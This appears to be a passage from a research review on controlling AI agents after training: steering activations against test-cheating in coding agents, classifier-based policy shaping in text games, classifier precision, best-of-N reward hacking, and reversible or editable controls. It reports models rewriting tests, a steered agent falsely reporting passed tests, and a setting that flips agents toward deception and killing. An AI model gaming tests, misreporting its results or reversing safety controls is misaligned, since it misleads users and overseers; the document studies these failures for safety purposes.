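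Capping did not clearly outperform ordinary steering. Subtracting 4 units of the same direction everywhere reduced cheating to 2 per cent and gave a solve rate of 70 per cent. The best result came from a vector that the researchers optimised directly to make honest sentences more likely and cheating sentences less likely. Adding 16 units of this vector eliminated cheating and gave a solve rate of 82 per cent, but the next higher strength gave 72 per cent, so the apparent gain in skill is probably noise.

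A written list of principles against reward hacking, shown in the last row of the table, worked about as well as steering and needed no access to the activations, which weakens the case for all these methods. Meek and colleagues expect such instructions to work less well in very long tasks, or when several agents give one another conflicting orders. They may well be right, since models in other experiments have cheated despite being told not to. But instructions were the simplest control and were good enough on these tasks, so developers should try them before building anything more complicated.

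### Steering away from a failing task

In one such experiment, reported in *Breaking Bad* (Fischl-Lanzoni, Pandey and colleagues, 2026), Qwen3.6-27B cheated in 97 per cent of runs on one impossible coding task, although the instructions told it not to modify the tests. The researchers suspected that repeated failure makes a model more likely to cheat. They had the model write stories in which everyday jobs, such as tuning a piano or baking a soufflé, went well or badly. None of the stories mentioned cheating. The difference between the model's average activations for the two sets of stories gave a direction that the researchers call "task badness".

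Subtracting more of the direction steadily reduced cheating on the task, from 97 per cent without steering to 83, 39, 10 and 0 per cent at strengths of −0.125, −0.25, −0.375 and −0.5. Steering strength is measured as a fraction of the length of the activations.

Two comparisons suggest that the content of the direction caused most of this change. Adding the direction on a second task raised cheating from 41 to 87 per cent. In the text games, by contrast, steering towards violations reduced their total almost as much as steering away from them, which suggested that steering disrupted the agents. A random direction of the same size also did not change the rate of cheating on the first task. Disruption or a general effect of mood may still play a part, because subtracting a direction for nostalgia reduced cheating to 83 per cent.

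The method also reduced cheating in two other models. Within each row of the table, the stronger setting is twice the weaker one.

| Model and task | Unsteered (%) | Weaker setting (%) | Stronger setting (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B, one impossible coding task | 97 | 39 | 0 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, programming with a forbidden answer function | 18.7 | 11.1 | 4.0 |
| Gemma-4-31B, impossible coding task | 42 | 31 | 20 |

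Steering away from pressure had no effect on Gemma in a business task where cheating meant copying a competitor's work. The instructions were ambiguous about whether the agent was allowed to open the competitor's file, and the model's reasoning gave no clear sign that it treated opening the file as wrong. This kind of steering may do little to reduce misconduct that a model does not represent as misconduct.

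### Costs that ordinary tests miss

At a strength of −0.25, Qwen's scores on four general tests stayed within two percentage points of their original values. At −0.5, its score fell by 5.8 points on school mathematics and 3.7 on a broad test of knowledge. These losses seem small, given that the control eliminated cheating.

The agent's transcripts show a much larger problem, which is that in 13 of 20 runs at −0.5 the agent repeatedly reported that a test had passed just after receiving a message that it had failed. In runs without cheating, the agent pointed out the contradictory tests in 99 per cent of its replies to a rejected submission at −0.25, but in only 10 per cent at −0.5. It had stopped cheating largely because it no longer registered failure. The cheating score would still be zero even if the agent gave a false answer to a user who asked whether the code worked, as it would at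 this setting.

A check on solvable tasks did not reveal this either. At −0.5, the agent solved the ordinary version of the task in all 20 attempts, because an agent that always believes it has passed is right whenever it has passed. Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues therefore recommend testing such controls on tasks where success depends on noticing failure. Their results favour a strength of about −0.25, at which the agent still cheats a good deal.

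Meek and colleagues found a different side effect outside programming. On 309 written requests that invited a model to game a stated measure of quality, Qwen3.5-27B did so 42 per cent of the time. The strongest version of a vector optimised to reduce gaming cut that to 6 per cent, but the share of unusable answers rose from 4 to 11 per cent. Subtracting the simple cheating direction cut gaming only to 28 per cent, but 1 per cent of answers were unusable.

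Adjusting the steering strength during a task might avoid some of these drawbacks. *Agent MechSuits* (2026) does this for agents that work through a command line. At each step, another language model tries several strengths and scores the resulting actions, weighting safety at 0.6 and usefulness at 0.4. The search adds delay and expense, and too much steering can still make the agent repeat itself or stop abruptly. *Safety Recovery in Reasoning Models Is Only a Few Early Steering Steps* (2026) intervenes less. When a step of a model's reasoning falls below a safety threshold, its method inserts a short phrase such as "Wait, think safely". A few early insertions greatly reduced the success of attempts to trick the models into harmful answers, and further ones added little. That test used single answers, though, and an agent may make its first dangerous decision much later in a task.

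### Models trained mainly on task reward

The Qwen, Gemma and GPT-OSS models had all been trained on a great deal of human writing, and probably on human preferences too, before they were steered. Such general models may lose less reward under a control because they have already learned other ways to do a task. Unlike a text-game agent, they were trained on text about side doors, bribes and polite requests, and can try one of these when a control makes violence less likely.

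One result on the MACHIAVELLI games fits this explanation. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) reports that violations by a Claude Sonnet 4.5 agent on one game fell from 21.5 to 12.7 per cent with no measurable loss of reward. The agent was not trained only for that game's reward, and may not have been trained on the game at all, so its result cannot be compared directly with the 47 per cent loss of points in the Kitware study. The game may also offer plenty of points for harmless choices, in which case any competent player could avoid some violations and lose few points.

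There is much less evidence about models trained mainly on task reward. In the closest study, *From Rebound to Remedy*, Wu and Tang (2026) trained two small models, Phi-4-mini and Llama-3.2-3B, on programming problems with a reward of 3 for passing all the tests and 0.5 for code that compiled. The models could also rewrite the tests, and they learned to do so when honest solutions earned too little.

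Wu and Tang used pairs of everyday sentences to find a direction for taking shortcuts. It was almost identical before and after reward training, and it separated cheating attempts from other attempts very well. A developer might therefore find the direction in the original model and still use it once the model has learned to cheat, which is encouraging for control after training. But Wu and Tang steered the models while they were learning. They conclude that lowering the training signal for attempts with a strong shortcut score suppresses cheating more robustly than steering does. A steered model that still cheats earns full reward for it, so learning can work against the steering. A finished model is no longer learning, so their comparison provides little evidence about how well steering would work there.

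For these models, the evidence is stronger for methods that act during training. *Countdown-Code* (2026) tested several on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct after first training it on examples that included cheating. All of them held the cheating rate below 20 per cent, but only two preserved honest performance: penalising detected cheating, and removing the cheating examples before reward training. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) instead penalises outputs that the initial model would rarely have produced, such as a newly discovered exploit. Cheating fell from 49.8 per cent to almost zero, and the model kept most of the accuracy gained from reward training. Blending a finished model with its earlier version would also use the difference between the two, but the model would have no chance to adapt to the restriction during training.

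Retraining a model after it has learned to reason can also weaken its reasoning. In *Safety Tax* (2025), training in mathematical reasoning made models less safe. Later training on short refusals restored much of their safety, but the reasoning accuracy of two of them, DeepSeek-32B and LIMO, fell by about 15 percentage points each. A control that lowered accuracy by only one or two points would be very attractive by comparison.

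More recent methods have reduced that loss, so control after training now compares less favourably. *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs* (2025) restricts safety training to a small adjustment of the weights. It reports safety comparable to full training and reasoning close to the original level, with slight losses in a few cases. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) traces much of the loss to safety examples written in a style unlike the model's own, and reduces it by rewriting them. *Beyond SFT* (2025) finds that reinforcement learning with a safety reward improves both safety and reasoning in models with up to 8 billion parameters.

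Training a model for reward on tasks does not always worsen its conduct. *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff* (2025) reports that a 7-billion-parameter model kept its safety guardrails after reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, while its reasoning stayed the same or improved slightly. A developer should therefore measure a task-trained model's conduct before adding any control.

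A better test of control after training would use a model such as DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which DeepSeek trained by reinforcement learning without first showing it example answers. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) found that R1-Zero exploited flawed tasks much more often than DeepSeek-V3, a related model with more conventional training. Researchers could blend R1-Zero with its base model, or steer it at several strengths, and measure how often it cheats and how often it succeeds honestly on the same tasks. If honest success fell as fast as cheating, the control would do little more than undo the training.

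## What the harm classifier misses and who controls it

Every control that acts on a finished agent needs a judgement of harm from outside the agent. If that judgement is wrong, raising the shaping weight only gives the error more influence. In the text-game study, classifiers supplied this judgement, and Mujtaba and colleagues published test scores for each one. On games that the classifiers had not trained on, the average accuracy was 88.8 per cent, the average recall 89.6 per cent and the average F1 score only 24.4 per cent. When violations are rare, the F1 score can be low even if accuracy and recall are high.

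### Why most flags are wrong

Accuracy is the share of all choices that a classifier labels correctly. Recall is the share of real violations that it flags. Precision is the share of its flags that are correct, and F1 combines precision and recall:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

F1 is low if either of the two is low. Mujtaba and colleagues report recall and F1 for each classifier but not precision, which follows by rearranging the formula:

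precision = F1 × recall / (2 × recall − F1).

For killing, recall is 0.942 and F1 is 0.203, so precision is about 0.11. Only about one flag in nine is right.

Counting cases shows how this happens. The published scores imply that about one choice in a hundred in the test games involves killing. Out of 10,000 choices, the classifier would then do roughly this:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
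| Killing | 94 | 6 | 100 |
| No killing | 743 | 9,157 | 9,900 |

The classifier wrongly flags only 7.5 per cent of the choices without killing, but such choices are so common that false alarms outnumber correct flags by about eight to one. Its accuracy is 92.5 per cent, but accuracy is close to useless as a measure here because a classifier that never flagged anything would be right 99 per cent of the time and catch no killings.

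The classifiers differ a great deal. The last two columns of the table are calculated from the published scores.

| Violation | Recall | F1 | Precision | Innocent choices flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physical harm | 0.963 | 0.613 | 45% | 5% |
| Deception | 0.853 | 0.435 | 29% | 9% |
| Killing | 0.942 | 0.203 | 11% | 8% |
| Stealing | 0.976 | 0.117 | 6% | 8% |
| Unfairness | 0.667 | 0.026 | 1.3% | 33% |

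For unfairness, about one flag in 75 is right, and the classifier still misses a third of the real cases.

Part of the problem is that Mujtaba and colleagues chose to train each classifier on equal numbers of positive and negative examples, because violations are so rare. A classifier trained this way gives a score of 50 per cent when the text contains no evidence either way. But if only one choice in a hundred involves killing, the real probability in that case is 1 per cent, and a score of 88 per cent would correspond to about 7 per cent. Flagging everything above 50 per cent therefore amounts to treating a missed killing as 99 times as bad as a false alarm. That ratio may be sensible for killing, but it came from the sampling rather than from a judgement about how bad each error is.

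### What false alarms cost

Mujtaba and colleagues acknowledge the low precision but prefer a classifier that catches nearly every violation. They argue that false alarms pose less risk in these games because they generally make the agents more cautious.

A false alarm about one harm can make another more likely. Suppose the killing classifier wrongly flags walking round the guard, perhaps because the passage mentions his sword. It scores killing and walking round at +2 and deceiving at −2. At α = 0.5, the agent deceives the guard 60 per cent of the time, compared with 37 per cent when the classifier is right. It kills him equally often in both cases.

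False alarms can also reduce reward, by an amount that depends on the type of control. A filter leaves the agent alone wherever nothing is flagged, so in harmless scenes it reduces reward only through false alarms. Suppose a perfect player needs ten right choices in a row, and a filter removes a right choice whenever the classifier wrongly flags it. If the errors are independent, the player succeeds 46 per cent of the time with the killing classifier and 2 per cent with the unfairness classifier. False alarms also make it less useful to restrict mixing to scenes with a flagged action, which would otherwise be an easy way to avoid disturbing the agent needlessly. In a scene with three harmless options, the killing classifier flags at least one about 21 per cent of the time, and the unfairness classifier about 70 per cent.

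With ordinary mixing, however, false alarms seem to explain little of the lost reward. At α = 0.5, the shaped agents earned 15.6 per cent of points on average, 14 percentage points less than the unshaped agent. If false alarms caused most of that loss, the agent with the unfairness classifier should have done far worse than the others. But the standard deviation between agents steered by different classifiers was only 0.5, so no single agent can be more than about two percentage points from the average.

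The likely reason is that mixing has no threshold. It applies softmax to the scores, so errors that raise every option's score equally make no difference, including the error from training on equal numbers. The classifier only has to rank the options within a scene correctly, and the killing classifier does this fairly well despite its low precision. When it makes every decision, the killing score is 50, compared with 100 for random play and 30 for a player that can read the true labels. This is about 71 per cent of the possible reduction, compared with about 13 per cent for the unfairness classifier.

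Mujtaba and colleagues are therefore probably right that false alarms matter little for reward with their method, but this would not hold for a filter or a strict ban. A direct test would mix the trained agent with the true labels at the same α. Any points it gained over the published agents would be the points lost to the classifier's errors, and the rest of the loss would come from mixing itself.

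### When reducing one harm increases another

Even a perfect classifier for killing would not determine what the agent does instead. Mujtaba and colleagues looked for effects on other violations by calculating rank correlations between types of violation across their steered agents. A rank correlation is positive if agents that score high on one violation tend to score high on the other, and negative if they tend to score low on it.

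Killing, physical harm, non-physical harm and stealing tend to rise and fall together, along with the measures of power. Agents that kill and harm others less tend to deceive and spy more, probably because in many scenes the alternative to violence is a milder wrong. This pattern is stronger when the agents are steered towards violations. It comes from these ten games and might be different in stories with more peaceful options.

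The trade-off is easy to miss because moderate shaping disturbs the agent's play, which lowers its scores for both violence and deception. An agent steered away from killing may deceive people less than the unshaped agent did, but more than an agent steered away from deception would.

In a further test, agents had to avoid two violations at once. The table gives scores at α = 0.5. Each column shows one violation, first when it was the only target and then when the agent also had to avoid another.

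| Other target | Deception | Non-physical harm | Physical harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79 | 89 | 85 |
| Deception | – | 98 | 100 |
| Non-physical harm | 88 | – | 93 |
| Physical harm | 90 | 89 | – |

Adding physical harm as a second target leaves the score for non-physical harm unchanged, but adding deception raises it by 9. This fits the correlations, since the two kinds of harm tend to occur together and deception often replaces them. The physical harm column is less certain because the study gives 104 elsewhere for the single-target agent.

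The evidence that less violence causes more deception is weaker in this experiment. Steering the agents away from deception and towards physical harm gave a deception score of 90, the same as steering them away from both. Mujtaba and colleagues chose these three violations because they are common and not strongly correlated, so the experiment was unlikely to reveal the sharpest conflicts.

In all these runs, the two classifiers had equal weight, so at α = 0.5 each had a quarter of the total weight in the decision. Equal weighting assumes that the two harms are equally bad, which can give absurd results. In the scene where the player can either kill the wounded man or rob him, the killing classifier might score the two options at +2 and −2, and the stealing classifier might score them at −2 and +2. Averaging their probabilities would then give each option one half. An operator who asked for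 less killing and less stealing would get an agent that, at α = 1, kills the man half the time.

Giving the killing classifier nine times the weight would reduce this to about 11 per cent. Applying the killing classifier first, and using the stealing classifier only to choose among the remaining options, would reduce it to zero. Equal weights don't guarantee equal influence, because a classifier with more extreme scores produces more lopsided probabilities and so has more effect on the average. Mujtaba and colleagues acknowledge that real applications often need unequal weights but don't test any.

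### Strong selection favours the classifier's mistakes

Test scores such as recall measure a classifier's errors on choices collected in advance. But a control picks the options that score best, including any that the classifier has overrated. The more candidates it searches, the more likely it is to find one. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) calls this a winner's curse, after the bidder who wins an auction by overestimating the item's worth. It defines a hacking threshold, beyond which stronger selection distorts a model's output without improving true quality.

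The arithmetic can be severe. Suppose a safety filter lets through some unsafe answers, and 1 per cent of all candidate answers are unsafe ones that pass the filter and also have a higher reward score than any safe answer. A program that generates N candidates and keeps the best one picks an unsafe answer with probability at least

1 − 0.99^N,

which is about 63 per cent for 100 candidates and 99 per cent for 500. Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto (2026), in *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling*, prove a more general version of this result. The risk depends on how highly the reward score ranks the filter's mistakes as well as on how many mistakes there are.

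They also measured the effect in a language model, Qwen2.5-7B. For each of 714 harmful requests, they sampled up to 256 answers, discarded those that a safety filter rejected, and kept the remaining answer with the highest reward score. A separate classifier then judged whether that answer was safe.

| Reward model | Unsafe, 1 candidate | Unsafe, 256 candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Beaver | 9.1% | 13.4% |
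| Skywork | 9.1% | 6.8% |

Both rows used the same candidates, filter and final judge. A wider search found more of the filter's mistakes with Beaver, because Beaver ranked them highly, but fewer with Skywork. So strong selection does not always make a filter less safe, and the filter's accuracy alone is not enough to predict whether it will. The final judge was also a learned classifier, so its errors may affect these rates.

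*Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking* (Khattar, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found a similar problem in a simulated robot arm. A fixed policy proposed several movements, and a program chose the one with the highest score for safety and progress. The researchers deliberately added errors to the simulator that calculated the scores. Across 60 tasks, choosing among 75 movements instead of taking the first one reduced the share of episodes with a safety violation from 10.3 to 9.1 per cent. With an accurate simulator, the share fell to 4.5 per cent, so the errors removed about four fifths of the safety benefit.

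A stricter rule, under which the program considered only movements it predicted to be safe, did not solve this. The number of unsafe movements it chose rose from 95 with five candidates to 161 with 75 candidates. Some of this rise may have occurred because Khattar and colleagues left out situations in which every candidate looked unsafe, which are more common with five candidates.

High accuracy in advance does not prevent failure either. In *Goodhart in the Planner* (Bakshi and Bose, 2026), a simulated robot planned its movements using a reward model trained on human judgements. One author compared 300 pairs of short clips of a robot opening a drawer, and nearly 98 per cent of his definite judgements agreed with the true ranking. The planner's starting policy opened the drawer in all ten runs, but when the planner searched hard for the highest predicted reward, it opened the drawer in none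 of twenty.

Bakshi and Bose prove a bound that helps to compare this with policy shaping. Let σ be the spread of the scorer's errors across the available options. If a program takes the best-scoring of N options instead of choosing at random, then the difference between its predicted and its true gain is at most

σ√(N − 1).

For a menu of three, this is about 1.4σ, compared with 16σ for 256 candidates, so a text-game classifier is under much less pressure than these filters. The finished agent has also never trained against the classifier, so it has had no chance to learn which harmful actions the classifier misses. In contrast, an agent trained with a classifier's penalty earns the full reward when it stumbles on a missed violation, and learns to repeat it. The finished agent would lose this advantage if the developers later retrained it with the control switched on, or if an attacker could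 study the classifier.

Khattar and colleagues also let the program choose at random among the 75 movements, with higher probabilities for better scores. For a simulated arm that responded too weakly, this reduced violations from 7.8 to 5.2 per cent and increased safe completions from 48.7 to 53.0 per cent. No single level of randomness worked best for every type of error, so people would have to test different levels for each use.

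### Reversing the control

A classifier that detects harmful actions can be used to choose them as well as to avoid them. In the text-game method, each violation has a setting, 0 for "reduce" or 1 for "increase", that determines whether the program reverses the sign of the classifier's scores. Changing this setting for the conscience-trained agents largely undid their training at α = 0.8. The effect grew with α, as the table shows.

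| α, steering towards the violation | Deception | Killing | Unfairness | Points (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No shaping | 98 | 102 | 121 | 27.7 |
| 0.2 | 116 | 102 | 109 | 18.7 |
| 0.4 | 131 | 124 | 119 | 17.4 |
| 0.6 | 143 | 139 | 104 | 16.0 |
| 0.8 | 162 | 163 | 108 | 14.6 |

The program changes the agents' probabilities after they have computed them, so the agents did not need retraining and could not prevent the change. Unfairness did not rise, probably because its classifier is too inaccurate to help raise or lower it.

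Mujtaba and colleagues present this reversibility as an advantage. The people who trained an agent may have chosen the wrong values, or the agent may move to a setting where conduct it was trained to avoid is acceptable. In network defence, for example, a defender that sets up decoys is deceiving the attacker. A company that bought a defender trained never to deceive would want to undo that part of the training, and changing one setting would be much cheaper than training a new defender.

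The argument against such a setting is that anyone who gains access to it can use it. *Model Editing as a Double-Edged Sword* (Huang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) shows that language models have the same problem. Model editing changes a small part of a model so that it gives a chosen answer to a chosen question. In one scenario, a student discussing a group project can either share the credit or exaggerate his own part, and an edit can push the model towards either answer. The researchers tested nine models with public weights and twenty commercial ones, and found that edits worked in both directions. A single edit could also change a model's moral judgements in unrelated scenarios.

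Harmful edits to Llama-3-8B were hard to notice because its scores on four tests of knowledge and reasoning stayed within about one percentage point of the originals. One test was probably too easy to reveal much, since the model scored 99.6 per cent on it before editing, but the other three could have shown a large drop. Someone who reversed a text-game agent would be easier to catch, because the agent's points drop by nearly half and the altered setting is visible outside the agent.

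Newer commercial models resisted harmful edits better than older ones. But Huang and colleagues could edit these models only by adding text to the prompt, so the result does not show that the models would resist changes to their weights. The scenarios were also written questions, which are weaker evidence of how a model behaves than a long task would be. The researchers call for better ways to detect such edits and for rules on their use, but test no safeguards.

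A developer using policy shaping could let operators raise or lower α but require a second person's approval to change the direction, and could keep a record of every change. These safeguards would not stop someone who controls the whole program, because that person could remove the classifier.

### Who should choose the values and the weight

The strongest argument for leaving the choice to local operators is that they know what is at stake. In the network study, Mujtaba and colleagues point out that isolating or rebuilding compromised machines can limit an intrusion but cuts off legitimate users, while leaving a machine running can expose its data. A hospital under attack may need its patient records to stay available, whereas a law firm might rather shut down for a day than let its files leak. Priorities can also change during an attack. A distant authority that set one weight for everyone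 would get it wrong for many of them. The text-game study argues more broadly that values differ between cultures and communities, and that training in one fixed set of norms ignores this.

Letting operators choose the weight α works less well when somebody else suffers the harm. The operator of a sales agent gains from each sale, and the customer the agent deceives has no access to α, so the operator would have a reason to keep the weight low or even reverse it. Urgency could also affect the choice. The language models that Zhao and colleagues tested broke far more rules when a request sounded urgent, and a tired operator might well turn down the weight in a crisis, since anyone can do so in a second.

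Fixed minimum standards would protect people who have no say. But a standard that relies on a poor classifier can do a lot of damage when applied everywhere. A universal ban on unfairness, enforced with the text-game classifier, would block about a third of all innocent choices and miss a third of the unfair ones. A mistaken standard is also harder to correct than a mistaken setting, because the people who notice the mistake cannot change it. These are good reasons to keep the list of fixed rules short and limit it to grave acts that a classifier can recognise reliably.

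A reasonable division would be to set a minimum standard for a few such acts and leave the rest to operators. It would be better for that standard to limit how often the agent commits the act than to require a minimum α. An agent steered away from killing at α = 0.5 still scores 101 for killing, about the same as random play, so every operator could comply with a minimum α of 0.5 and achieve very little. People outside the operator's organisation should check that the limit is met. They would need their own labels, because with the operator's classifier they would miss the same six killings in every hundred.
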